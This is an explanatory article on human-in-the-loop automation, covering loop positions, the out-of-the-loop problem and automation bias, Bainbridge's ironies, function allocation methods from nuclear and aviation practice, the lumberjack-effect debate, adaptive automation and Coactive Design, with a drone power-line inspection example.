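# Human-in-the-loop automation: design frameworks and how policy can find where people need support

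## What it means to have a person in the loop

In human-in-the-loop automation, a machine does part of a job and a person takes part in its individual decisions or actions. The person might approve each step, correct the output, or take over when the machine reaches its limits. Airliners, power stations, hospital diagnostic software and the programs that help officials decide who gets a benefit all work this way. An operator is the person who works with such a system and can intervene in it. An operator whose main duty is watching for failures is better called an "overseer".

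Automation seldom removes people altogether. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) started from an observation by Bibby and colleagues (1975) that even highly automated electric power networks need people to supervise, adjust, maintain and improve them. Automation changes the work those people do and whether they can still do it well. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that regulators who worry about an automated system often respond by requiring or encouraging a person's involvement in it. Involving a person does not ensure that they can achieve anything there.

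### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is probably a control loop, a term from engineering. A controller senses the state of something, acts to bring it closer to a goal, senses the result and acts again. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) traces one of the earliest uses of the phrase to a 1972 patent on automated aircraft control. Its inventor, Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace, described a computer directing the planes while the human controller stayed "out of the loop".

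A pilot flying by hand sees the nose drop, pulls back, feels the aircraft respond and eases off. With the autopilot on, the machine does all of that. *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the pilot's new position as "a managerial role". The pilot no longer moves the controls but must stay vigilant, checking that the system does what the pilot intended and that altitude, airspeed and position stay within limits. Job titles also reflect how much of flying is now monitoring. Airlines used to call the crew member with monitoring duties the "pilot not flying"; in 2003 the FAA pressed for "pilot monitoring", arguing that a title should describe what someone does.

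Merat and colleagues, a working group of researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan, define the three positions by whether a person has physical control and whether they are monitoring. They wrote about driving, but their definitions apply equally well to the pilot.

| Position | Controlling by hand? | Monitoring? | The pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Yes | Yes | Flies by hand and follows what the aircraft is doing |
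| On the loop | No | Yes | Lets the autopilot fly and keeps checking it |
| Out of the loop | No | No | Lets the autopilot fly and attends to something else |
| Out of the loop | Yes | No | Flies by hand with attention elsewhere |

The group treats these as regions on a continuum. One person can also hold two positions at once, because designers automate specific tasks and never simply "the aircraft", as the FAA puts it in a framework on aircraft automation. A pilot who steers by hand while an autothrottle holds the speed is in the loop for steering and on the loop for speed.

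Definitions are looser outside vehicles, where there may be no controls to hold. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as anyone involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. That includes a doctor who chooses whether to consult a diagnostic tool, a commander who declines a target the software recommends, and people whom other writers would place "on" the loop. If a company's software rejects job applicants and nobody reviews the rejections, people are "off" the loop. Crootof and colleagues deliberately don't require the person to be effective, because they wanted to include the many people whom the law puts into a process without making sure they can do anything useful.

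A finer distinction concerns how much the person can change. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, separate a person who can only let a machine proceed or stop it from one whose answers shape the result. Their example is a route planner. It might offer the driver one route to accept or reject, or several to choose from, or it might work through the trip with the driver from the choice of destination onward. All three have a human in them. In the first, the driver contributes nothing to the route except a veto, though a veto can still matter a good deal for safety. (A person who sets the system's overall functioning, without necessarily touching single decisions, is "in command".)

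Chiodo and colleagues use "out of the loop" for a system that runs without human intervention, while Merat and colleagues use it for a person who is present, and perhaps responsible, but has lost track of what is happening. "Off the loop" is a clearer name for the first case, because it leaves "out of the loop" for the second.

People who agree that there should be a human in the loop may have quite different jobs in mind, partly because the phrase comes from several traditions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe these in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*: in aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential acts, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback for training.

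### How a supervisor loses track

Monitoring an automated system requires situation awareness, which is researchers' term for perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. For example, a pilot perceives that the altimeter reading is falling, understands that the autopilot has left the assigned altitude, and anticipates a conflict with an aircraft below. A pilot who only reads the altimeter correctly is paying attention but has little situation awareness.

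Supervisors of automation tend to lose this awareness and, with time, the skill to act on it, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) attributes the loss of awareness to a combination of poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency and the mental disengagement of no longer doing the work. This loss of awareness has contributed to major accidents in power grids, oil drilling and aviation. One review that Endsley cites found 26 accidents at major airlines from 1972 to 2013 in which the pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing.

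Endsley's "automation conundrum" holds that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to know the critical facts and be able to take over. People have less reason to stay alert when a machine fails every few years than when it fails every hour. They are also poor judges of their own situation awareness, so they may not realise that they should be paying closer attention.

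Inattention is only part of the problem. The FAA (2022) describes a flight that lost nearly 10,000 feet and approached supersonic speed before the pilots recovered it, with no injuries. Investigators found that a failure in the autopilot could roll the aircraft into a bank so slowly that the crew might barely feel it. Without a view of the horizon, they could detect the roll only by watching the attitude instruments closely and continuously. The crew had lost the cues that a pilot flying by hand gets through the controls and had little in the cockpit to replace them, so it would be odd to call this a failure of character.

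Automation bias, a related hazard, is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Skitka, distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it, as when a crew overlooks a failing engine because no warning sounded. They make an error of commission when they follow the aid's directive without checking it or despite other evidence against it, as when a crew shuts down a healthy engine because of a false warning, even though the gauges show normal readings.

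The bias can affect people who are in the loop. An official who personally decides every case, with a software recommendation on the screen, is never out of the loop in the pilot's sense. But Endsley notes that people tend to anchor on a recommendation and then look for information with it already in mind. Keeping the official busy and attentive would not be enough to prevent this.

### Bainbridge's ironies

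Bainbridge drew these difficulties together early, and most later work refers back to her short paper. Writing mainly about industrial process plants, she argued that designers who think operators are unreliable and inefficient will try to eliminate them. Yet designers make errors too, and those errors can be a major source of operating trouble. Designers also leave operators with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, and operators often get little support for doing them.

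The tasks left to people include the hardest work in the plant, diagnosing faults and taking over when something has gone wrong. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over, just when the job calls for more skill than usual. If the plant then behaves oddly, the veteran cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction.

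Knowledge decays in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before taking over to build up this knowledge. A supervisor called to the controls by an alarm has to act without it.

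Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge, drawing on earlier vigilance research, argued that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective visual watch for much more than half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers can require operators to keep a log, but operators can write down the figures without paying attention to them.

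Bainbridge's more serious objection is that monitoring an automatic system is logically "an impossible task". Engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then they ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If rules fully specify the decisions, a computer can apply them faster, and to more variables, than anyone can follow in real time, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. And if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why the operator should make the final decision.

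That seems right for fast processes with fully specified rules, but too strong as a general claim. Recognising a bad result can take less ability than producing a good one, and some decisions allow days for review. Bainbridge herself observed that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice. Operators get the least practice in systems that almost never need help, which is why she suggested that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, software that carries out many steps with little human direction, and contend that overseeing them weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

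### Where the system needs a person, and what the person needs

Human-in-the-loop automation raises two questions that are easy to confuse but need separate answers. The first is where the system depends on a person, meaning the points at which safety or someone's rights would suffer if nobody acted or if somebody acted badly. The second is what that person needs to act well at those points.

Some functions need no person. Bainbridge considered failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, as in a pressurised water reactor. Better displays for the operator would not help with such failures. She argued that engineers must provide a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment, and that if they cannot, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Automatic shutdown is also the obvious choice where stopping is simple and cheap, but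 an aircraft cannot stop in flight, so a pilot or a machine has to keep it stable.

In other cases, a person is formally in charge at a moment when no one could help. Crootof and colleagues cite a finding by the US road safety regulator on Tesla's Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. In sixteen known instances, the software gave up control less than one second before impact, nominally putting the driver back in the loop. No training could enable a driver to understand the road and avoid a collision in that time, so the system has to hand over control earlier or not at all. Crootof and colleagues add that liability rules may reward the bad design, because a last-moment handover makes it more likely that the driver, rather than the developer, will be blamed.

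In the slow roll, by contrast, the aircraft did depend on its crew, and the crew could recover it once they knew what was happening. They lacked information, so removing the pilots or reminding them that they were responsible would have been the wrong answer.

The reason for having a person at that point also matters. Crootof and colleagues list other roles besides catching errors. A person may be there to give human consideration to someone affected by a decision, to be accountable, or to slow the process down. An official who hears appeals, for example, can take a week over a file and may need a faster alarm less than the power to reverse the outcome.

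What the person needs at such a point is operator support, and it comes in six kinds: information, time, skill, authority, tools and staffing.

Information lets the operator see what the machine is doing and what it should be doing. Automatic control can make this difficult by compensating for a growing fault, which hides the fault until it is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Operators need time to work out what is happening as well as to react, although a thoroughly practised first response can sometimes give them a few more minutes. They also need skill in both manual control and the newer work of supervising, so a pilot with an autopilot has more skills to maintain than a pilot without one. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which advises airlines on procedures and training, covers manual flying, the management of automated systems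 and monitoring.

Authority is permission to intervene and enough backing to use it. The failures listed by Chiodo and colleagues include operators who have too little power and operators who lack the courage to halt a process. Tools are the practical means of acting, such as a working override or a way to trace how the computer reached its decision. A caseworker may have the right to reverse an automated refusal but no function on the screen for doing so. Staffing means having enough well-rested people with time in their workload for checking. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention.

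A surplus of one of the six rarely makes up for a lack of another. For example, excellent instruments are little use to a pilot with two seconds left. Nor can any of the six guarantee that the overseer's intentions match the purpose of the oversight. Sterz and colleagues, whose work Chiodo and colleagues build on, hold that effective oversight requires this match as well as understanding, self-control and the power to intervene.

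## Dividing work between people and machines

The support an operator needs depends on the job, which designers define through function allocation. This means deciding which functions of a system people will perform, which ones machines will perform and which ones they will share. A function is something the system has to achieve, such as stopping a reactor. It becomes a task when designers assign it to a person or a machine.

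Function allocation deals mostly with where a system needs a person, and less with what that person needs to do the work. But a bad division of work can leave an operator with a job that is impossible even with support.

### Allocating functions step by step

The nuclear industry has some of the most detailed written procedures for dividing work between people and machines. An expert group formed by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1989 set one out in *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992). Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, who work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reviewed four decades of methods in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role of Automation* (2025). One of their examples, a burst tube in a steam generator, illustrates how the procedure works. In many reactors, radioactive water from the core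 runs through thin tubes inside a steam generator and boils clean water on the other side. If a tube bursts, radioactive water leaks into the steam system.

The designers begin with goals, which for a nuclear power station are to generate electricity and protect the public from radiation. They then identify the functions that achieve those goals and divide them until each is small enough to assign to people or machines. After a steam generator tube bursts, for example, the plant has to stop the nuclear reaction, seal off the damaged generator and keep the core cool. The IAEA group wanted this analysis to cover abnormal conditions above all.

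Next, the designers ask whether automation is mandatory, for example because safety requires it, and whether it is achievable. Dickerson and colleagues ask these questions about automating a whole system, and note that designers can rarely answer yes to both. The questions work just as well for a single function. Automation is both mandatory and achievable for stopping the reaction, so the reactor shuts itself down, and the operator steps in only if the automatic shutdown fails.

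In a slide presentation on the review, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About Advanced Forms of Autonomy*, Dickerson presents the other answers as a decision tree. If automation is mandatory but not fully achievable, designers automate everything they can and allocate the rest. If automation is not mandatory, designers work out what people must do and then choose how much of the remainder to automate, if any.

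To help with that choice, the IAEA group sorted functions into four classes:

- Machines must perform functions that exceed human abilities, such as processing large amounts of data quickly. The group also put here functions where an error would be severe or hard to correct.
- Machines are the better choice for work that people could do but that is long, monotonous or risky, such as inspecting steam generator tubes.
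- People should perform functions that call for flexibility and inference, especially in accidents that nobody foresaw.
- People and machines should share functions such as responding to alarms, where a machine detects a condition and a person judges what to do about it.

Only the first class is absolute. The others depend on judgement, and also on cost, regulation and the operating company's existing practices.

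Sealing off the damaged steam generator could go in more than one class. The operator currently follows a written procedure to stop the main feedwater to that generator, close its steam and drain valves, and redirect the auxiliary feedwater to the others. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that automation could take over these steps while the operator concentrates on harder decisions. The IAEA group would probably have agreed, since it already considered an operator following a fixed script to be a form of automation. Cooling the core at that moment needs neither an operator nor a computer, because natural circulation moves the water.

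The last step is to revise the assignments. The IAEA group treated the first set as a hypothesis, because each decision affects others and much of the information arrives late. Designers have to look at each operator's whole job under the worst conditions. They also have to check that the operator has enough to do in quiet periods, because they can't employ a fraction of a person the way they can run a machine at a tenth of its capacity. Mock-ups and simulators help, since a task that looks easy on paper may be impossible in the time available. The group expected designers to need several rounds of revision and to find more than one satisfactory division of work.

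People can work from a vaguer specification than machines can, so designers may leave a function to the operator simply because nobody finished specifying it. This is one source of the arbitrary leftover tasks that Bainbridge complained about.

The IAEA group also advised against handing an automated task back to people when the machine fails. Designers usually automated the task because it exceeded human abilities. This advice is compatible with leaving unforeseen accidents to operators. Shutting down a reactor by hand takes one practised action, and managing a strange accident may take hours of thought, but neither requires the rapid corrections that a control system makes.

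### The Fitts list

Dividing functions between people and machines requires some idea of what each is good at. The best-known attempt to describe this is a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published in 1951, in a report on air navigation and traffic control. Researchers often call this approach "HABA-MABA", for "humans are better at, machines are better at", or "MABA-MABA", where the first M stands for "men". Dickerson and colleagues give the list as follows, in slightly different words.

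| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint sights and sounds | Reacting fast to control signals, and using great force with smoothness and precision |
| Picking out patterns in what they see and hear | Doing routine work over and over |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information for a short time and then wiping it |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant facts | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
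| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Parts of the list are out of date. A database is now the obvious choice for storing large amounts of information, and AI systems recognise many patterns very well. The list also compares abilities one at a time, so it does not help a designer judge whether the tasks left to the operator form a sensible job.

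Many of the papers that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed still divide work by comparing the strengths of people and machines, as Fitts did in 1951, though few mention him. Dickerson divides the work of programming with AI in the same way. The AI writes and improves the code and spots syntax errors, while the person plans the analysis, evaluates the code and understands what the results mean. AI models can already do much of the person's share, so this division may become outdated sooner than Fitts's.

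### Levels and stages of automation

A list with two columns has no good place for work that a person and a machine do together. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a scale of ten levels. In the form that later researchers usually use, it runs as follows:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
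2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
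10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

Level 5 is "management by consent", which keeps the person in the loop for every action. Level 6 is a form of "management by exception", in which the person is on the loop and the machine goes ahead unless they object. If the person isn't paying attention, a level 6 machine will act anyway, while a level 5 machine will wait for approval.

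The scale mainly describes who makes a decision. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens extended it to four stages of work, each with its own level of automation. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. A hospital system that monitors a patient and delivers a drug might look like this.

| Stage | What the machine does | What the doctor does | Level of automation |
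|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Measures vital signs and flags abnormal ones | Looks at the flagged signs | High |
| Analysing information | Combines the signs into a likely diagnosis | Checks the diagnosis | Medium |
| Deciding | Lists possible treatments | Chooses one | Low |
| Acting | Delivers the dose through an infusion pump | Can stop the pump | High |

The hospital could change one row and leave the rest alone. For example, it could fully automate the diagnosis and still have the doctor choose the treatment without help, a difference that a single number for the whole system would not show.

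Airlines ran into that problem. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning quote an FAA working group on several airlines that had written rigid levels of automation into their policies. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features separately, and the resulting combinations don't fall into a single order from less to more automation. The airlines eventually dropped the levels and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. Jamieson also describes a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, where a speaker asked whether anyone had found the levels useful and nobody said yes.

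Other designers still want a common vocabulary. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes building one from levels of automation and patterns for human-machine teams. Levels may well be good enough for that, but predicting how operators will perform is much more demanding.

### What higher automation costs

Researchers say a system has a higher "degree of automation" when the machine works at a higher level within a stage or also takes on later stages. Many researchers expect more automation to help while it works but do more harm when it fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

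Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested this in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, first from least to most automated and then by their results, with ties wherever a difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. This is the number of pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, scaled to run from −1 to +1 and adjusted for ties. For example, if the most automated of three systems gives the best results and the other two tie, two pairs agree, none disagree, and tau is about 0.82. The researchers then averaged the taus across experiments.

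| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All of these except the workload figure were statistically significant at the usual threshold, though situation awareness only just met it. Tau measures how consistently results rise or fall with automation, not by how much, so −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by a third.

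The drawbacks of automation looked greatest where it moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation. That is plausible, but only two of the six experiments measured what happened when people had to take over, which is very little evidence for a design rule.

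The researchers also doubted the popular advice that a medium degree of automation is best. They found no threshold below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks. If taking over manually is a serious concern, they recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning objected that most of this evidence came from students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and only two of those clearly had professionals doing work like their own. Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure. Airline pilots did better with more automation in routine conditions, but that experiment did not measure how they took over after a breakdown.

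*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reanalysed four studies from realistic nuclear control-room simulators. In one, from 2009, automation took the plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers expected operators to fall out of the loop and searched the data for signs of it. Experts examined 17 probable cases but did not find the expected deterioration.

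In a 1998 study, experts classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check this by calculating how often and for how long automatic devices had been active, but they could justify almost any classification depending on the formula. A law relating performance to the degree of automation is of little use if researchers cannot agree on which of two real situations is more automated.

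The remaining studies, both from 2002, tested computerised operating procedures. In the first, automation made routine work more efficient and had no effect on workload, situation awareness or the handling of failures. However, most participants were engineers, and they worked alone, unlike real control-room operators.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) describes the second study, which used licensed crews to compare a manual procedure with three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what was predicted, and the study found no effect on workload or on how crews dealt with failures. But the 2018 analysis shows that the operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased.

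Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where "DOA" stands for degree of automation. Their most important point is that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as a procedure system that suggests the wrong step. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed to close while the computerised procedure kept working. It would be no surprise if a working procedure system helped a crew to deal with a stuck valve.

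They also criticised the measure of situation awareness. Operators had to say which plant readings were important, so they could score well without knowing whether the valve was open or closed. Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and the experiment did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after a failure. Wickens and colleagues also thought the operators' complaints deserved more weight.

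These are good reasons not to treat the nuclear experiment as a refutation. But the students in the meta-analysis still differ from licensed operators, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces. A regulator could reasonably use the lumberjack effect as a reason to test a highly automated system with its real operators, but not as evidence of how the test would turn out.

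Such a test would need to vary which parts of the automation fail. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), an experiment on detecting aircraft conflicts, combined a simple aid that highlighted aircraft with more extensive automation. The results suggest that the aid can help when the more extensive automation fails, as long as the aid stays reliable. If both fail, the aid can make things worse, apparently because people rely on the highlighting to decide where to look.

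### When the machine changes the task

Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticized the whole approach in their 2002 paper "MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?". They argued that giving part of the work to a machine changes the rest of it, which designers overlook when they treat allocation as substitution. The machine creates new tasks, such as setting it up and keeping track of what it is doing, and it changes what people are good at. Designers should therefore ask how people and machines will work together, as well as who does what. Crootof, Kaminski and Price make a similar criticism of lawmakers, who they say fall into a "MABA-MABA trap".

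An example from the IAEA group fits this argument well. Reactors have automatic protection systems because people are too slow and error-prone for the job. Somebody then has to test those systems, and plants often gave the testing to their staff, whose mistakes could degrade the protection or shut down the reactor. Automation had removed one opportunity for human error and created another, in a place where a designer looking only at the original function would not have thought to look. (The group's solution was to automate the testing as well.)

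Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defended the Fitts list in 2014. They judged it by criteria for scientific theories, such as plausibility, simplicity and how widely it applies, and concluded that it does well. In their view, it captures the most important regularity in the history of automation, which is that machines take over functions once they perform them better than people.

Both positions seem partly right. The list is a decent guide to which functions will move to machines but a poor one to the job left for people. It leaves out, for example, two questions that Jamieson and Skraaning raise: whether a control-room crew should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one operator should communicate with the automation or the whole crew should hear the exchange. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels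 of automation.

### Adaptive automation

Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, blames many of automation's problems on a fixed division of work, in which designers usually choose the type and level of automation in advance and don't change them. Adaptive automation changes the division of work while the system is running. It might take tasks from an overloaded operator and return some when the operator has too little to do.

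Dickerson and colleagues describe an assembly line where an algorithm first divides the work between a person and a robot according to how demanding each task is. The system then monitors the person's speed and errors. If the person slows down or makes too many mistakes, the robot takes on more tasks, then gives them back when the person's performance improves.

Automation can also change a task without taking it over completely. The machine might do one part, such as identifying targets while the person decides what to do about them, or it might make the task require less thought.

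Designers have several choices of trigger:

- The person's performance, such as their speed or number of errors.
- Physiological signs of workload.
- The work itself, such as a rise in the number of tasks or the rate at which events arrive.
- A threshold that designers set in advance, using simulations or an analysis of the tasks.
- The operator's own request. Researchers call this "adaptable" automation, to distinguish it from systems that make the change themselves.

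Each way of deciding when to shift work between the operator and the machine has a weakness. A system that responds to errors helps only after the operator has started making them, which may be too late in a cockpit or a control room. Physiological signs are indirect, and a person can be tense without being overloaded. A threshold may not suit a situation its designers did not foresee. An operator who controls the changes has one more thing to manage when already busy.

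If the machine hands a task back to the operator without making this clear, the operator may think the machine is still doing it. The IAEA group wanted operators to see the current division of work at all times and to get an unmistakable signal whenever the system changes it. A system that reacts to small ups and downs in performance could also pass the same task back and forth, so it would need some delay or a gap between its thresholds for handing a task over and taking it back.

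Most of the papers that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed favour letting the operator start the change, partly to avoid such surprises. Operators can also take manual control from time to time, whatever their workload, to keep their skills.

Regulators are not fully ready for adaptive automation. According to an earlier NRC report cited by Dickerson and colleagues, the agency's guidance was adequate for reviewing how operators monitor a system and detect failures, but insufficient for judging the triggers and the operators' changing roles, which are the distinctive parts of an adaptive system.

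### Where the methods stand

The NRC's guidance on function allocation dates from 2012, but its main technical basis is from 1983. Dickerson and colleagues wanted to know whether anything better had appeared since. Their searches found 8,729 sources. They screened these by title, abstract and full text, then followed up the reference lists, and ended with 123.

Dickerson reports that 39% of these used qualitative methods, 27% mixed methods and 24% quantitative methods, and 10% fitted none of these categories. Qualitative methods describe possible divisions of work and give criteria for choosing between them, without measuring anything, while quantitative methods use models, simulations or performance data.

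Designers rely on description partly because they make their first allocations early, when they have no system to measure. Most of the qualitative methods derive from the ten levels or the four stages, which a designer can apply with expert judgement alone. Quantitative methods are more common in adaptive automation because it needs live data, whereas an allocation that stays fixed, or that changes only when the operator asks, does not.

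Good data are also scarce. Harold Price, an early specialist in function allocation, wrote in 1985 that methods for predicting human performance required large amounts of data specific to each new design. "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will," he concluded. Jamieson and Skraaning, who quote him, think he has turned out to be right. Dickerson and colleagues are more hopeful about simplified simulators, which researchers can use to collect data from many people who are not licensed operators. These data would help with simple, rule-based tasks, but they are open to the same objection that Jamieson and Skraaning made to experiments with students.

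Dickerson and colleagues found no meaningful trend over time in how quantitative the field was, even as computers improved (r = 0.04, p = 0.61).

Of the 123 sources, 111 discussed keeping people in the loop, and all of them favoured changing the division of work between people and machines over keeping it fixed. Most also recommended moderate automation, around levels 5 and 6. This agreement deserves some caution because counting recommendations doesn't measure how well an approach works, and the reviewers left out research on driving and medicine. They also skipped any search term that returned more than 1,000 results, relying on reference lists to catch what they missed.

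The advice on moderate automation also fits poorly with the meta-analysis. At levels 5 and 6, the computer chooses the action and the person only approves or vetoes it. Both levels are past the line where Onnasch and colleagues found the greatest drawbacks. Many of the same papers say that people should keep the decisions, but a person who approves a machine's choice decides much less than one who makes the choice.

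The usual reason for leaving decisions to people is that machines lack the necessary judgement, but this reason weakens as AI improves. A second reason is that someone must be able to take over from the machine, which remains true even if the machine's judgement is good. A designer should be clear about which reason applies.

Dickerson and colleagues found no method for plants whose safety depends partly on physics. New reactor designs make more use of natural processes and passive features, such as cooling by gravity or natural circulation, and a draft licensing rule from 2024 would have applicants include these when they allocate safety functions. With the older methods, designers assign each function to a person or a machine, and natural circulation is neither. People are still part of the system, though. A maintenance worker who leaves the wrong valve closed can stop the water from circulating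 long before any control room operator has a reason to check.

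## Designing automation that people can follow and direct

Even after a designer has decided which tasks go to the person and which to the machine, the person may be unable to follow what the machine is doing or change it. For example, a designer might sensibly let a drone's computer fly it and make a remote pilot responsible for preventing collisions, but then give the pilot a screen that doesn't show nearby obstacles. Several frameworks for designing how people and machines work together address this problem. They mostly help designers work out what an operator needs, though some also help identify where human involvement is necessary.

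### Coactive Design

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) developed a design method for people and robots working on the same task. After years of work on adaptive automation, they had found it hard to predict how each change would affect everything else. They concluded that designers should start from how people and machines rely on each other. For example, a pianist in a duet needs all of a soloist's skills, but also has to hear the other player and be heard.

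In their terms, someone is dependent when they lack the capacity to do an activity competently in a particular situation. Capacity covers knowledge, skills, abilities and resources such as time or battery charge. Interdependence is the set of relationships the parties use to make up for a missing capacity, or to give help that is useful but not required. A dependency is "hard" if the job cannot go ahead without help, as when a robot has to lift something too heavy for it. It is "soft" if help would only make the work faster or more reliable, as when one person tells another to watch their step.

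A remedy for one dependency can create another. For example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

Johnson and colleagues derive three requirements from this:

- **Observability.** Each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status, and what the other knows about the task and the surroundings.
- **Predictability.** Each party acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it.
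- **Directability.** Each party can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

The requirements apply to both the person and the machine, so a drone might need some sign that its pilot has looked away. Designers should meet each requirement only as far as needed, because too much information can be as much of a problem as too little.

Johnson and colleagues give a simple example that meets all three requirements, a robot from a 2001 thesis by Fong. The robot can steer around obstacles but can't always tell whether it could drive over one. When it is unsure, it sends a picture and a yes-or-no question to a person's handheld computer. The picture makes the obstacle observable, the answer directs the robot, and the person can count on the robot to ask before it goes ahead. If no answer comes in time, the robot decides for itself.

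### The interdependence analysis table

The main tool of Coactive Design is a table that analysts fill in from left to right. In the first columns, they break the task into subtasks, as in any task analysis. The next column lists the capacities each subtask requires, such as sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Each capacity has its own row because a person may be able to supply one but not another.

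The remaining columns come in sets, one for each way of sharing the work. The first column in a set is for the performer, who has the main responsibility for the subtask, and the others are for team members who might support the performer. The performer changes from one set to the next. Analysts colour each cell, and the colours mean different things in the performer and supporter columns.

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
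|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help, or the performer will fail |
| Red | Has none of the capacity | Cannot help |

If a performer's cell isn't green, the machine or person doing the task may need help. The supporter's cell beside it shows whether anyone can provide it. For each relationship they decide to support, the designers write down who must observe what, who must predict what and who must direct whom. They then build a feature that meets those requirements and check the table again, since the new feature can disrupt other relationships.

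### An illustration: inspecting a power line

In an invented example, an electricity company sends a drone along a power line to photograph the insulators, which hold the live wires away from the towers. The drone flies itself. A pilot several miles away watches video from its only camera and, under the company's manual, is responsible for preventing collisions. The drone moves sideways around each tower with the camera pointed at the insulators.

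| Subtask | Capacity needed | Drone performs | Pilot supports | Pilot performs | Drone supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to the next tower | Stay steady in gusts | Green | Red | Orange | Orange |
| Move around the tower | Detect wires to the side | Yellow | Red | Red | Orange |
| Move around the tower | Judge whether a gap is wide enough | Yellow | Yellow | Green | Green |
| Move around the tower | Stop | Green | Yellow | Green | Yellow |

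In the first row, the delay in the radio link prevents the pilot from correcting for gusts, so the drone has to steady itself. In that case, the company should spend its money on a better flight controller, not on the pilot's display.

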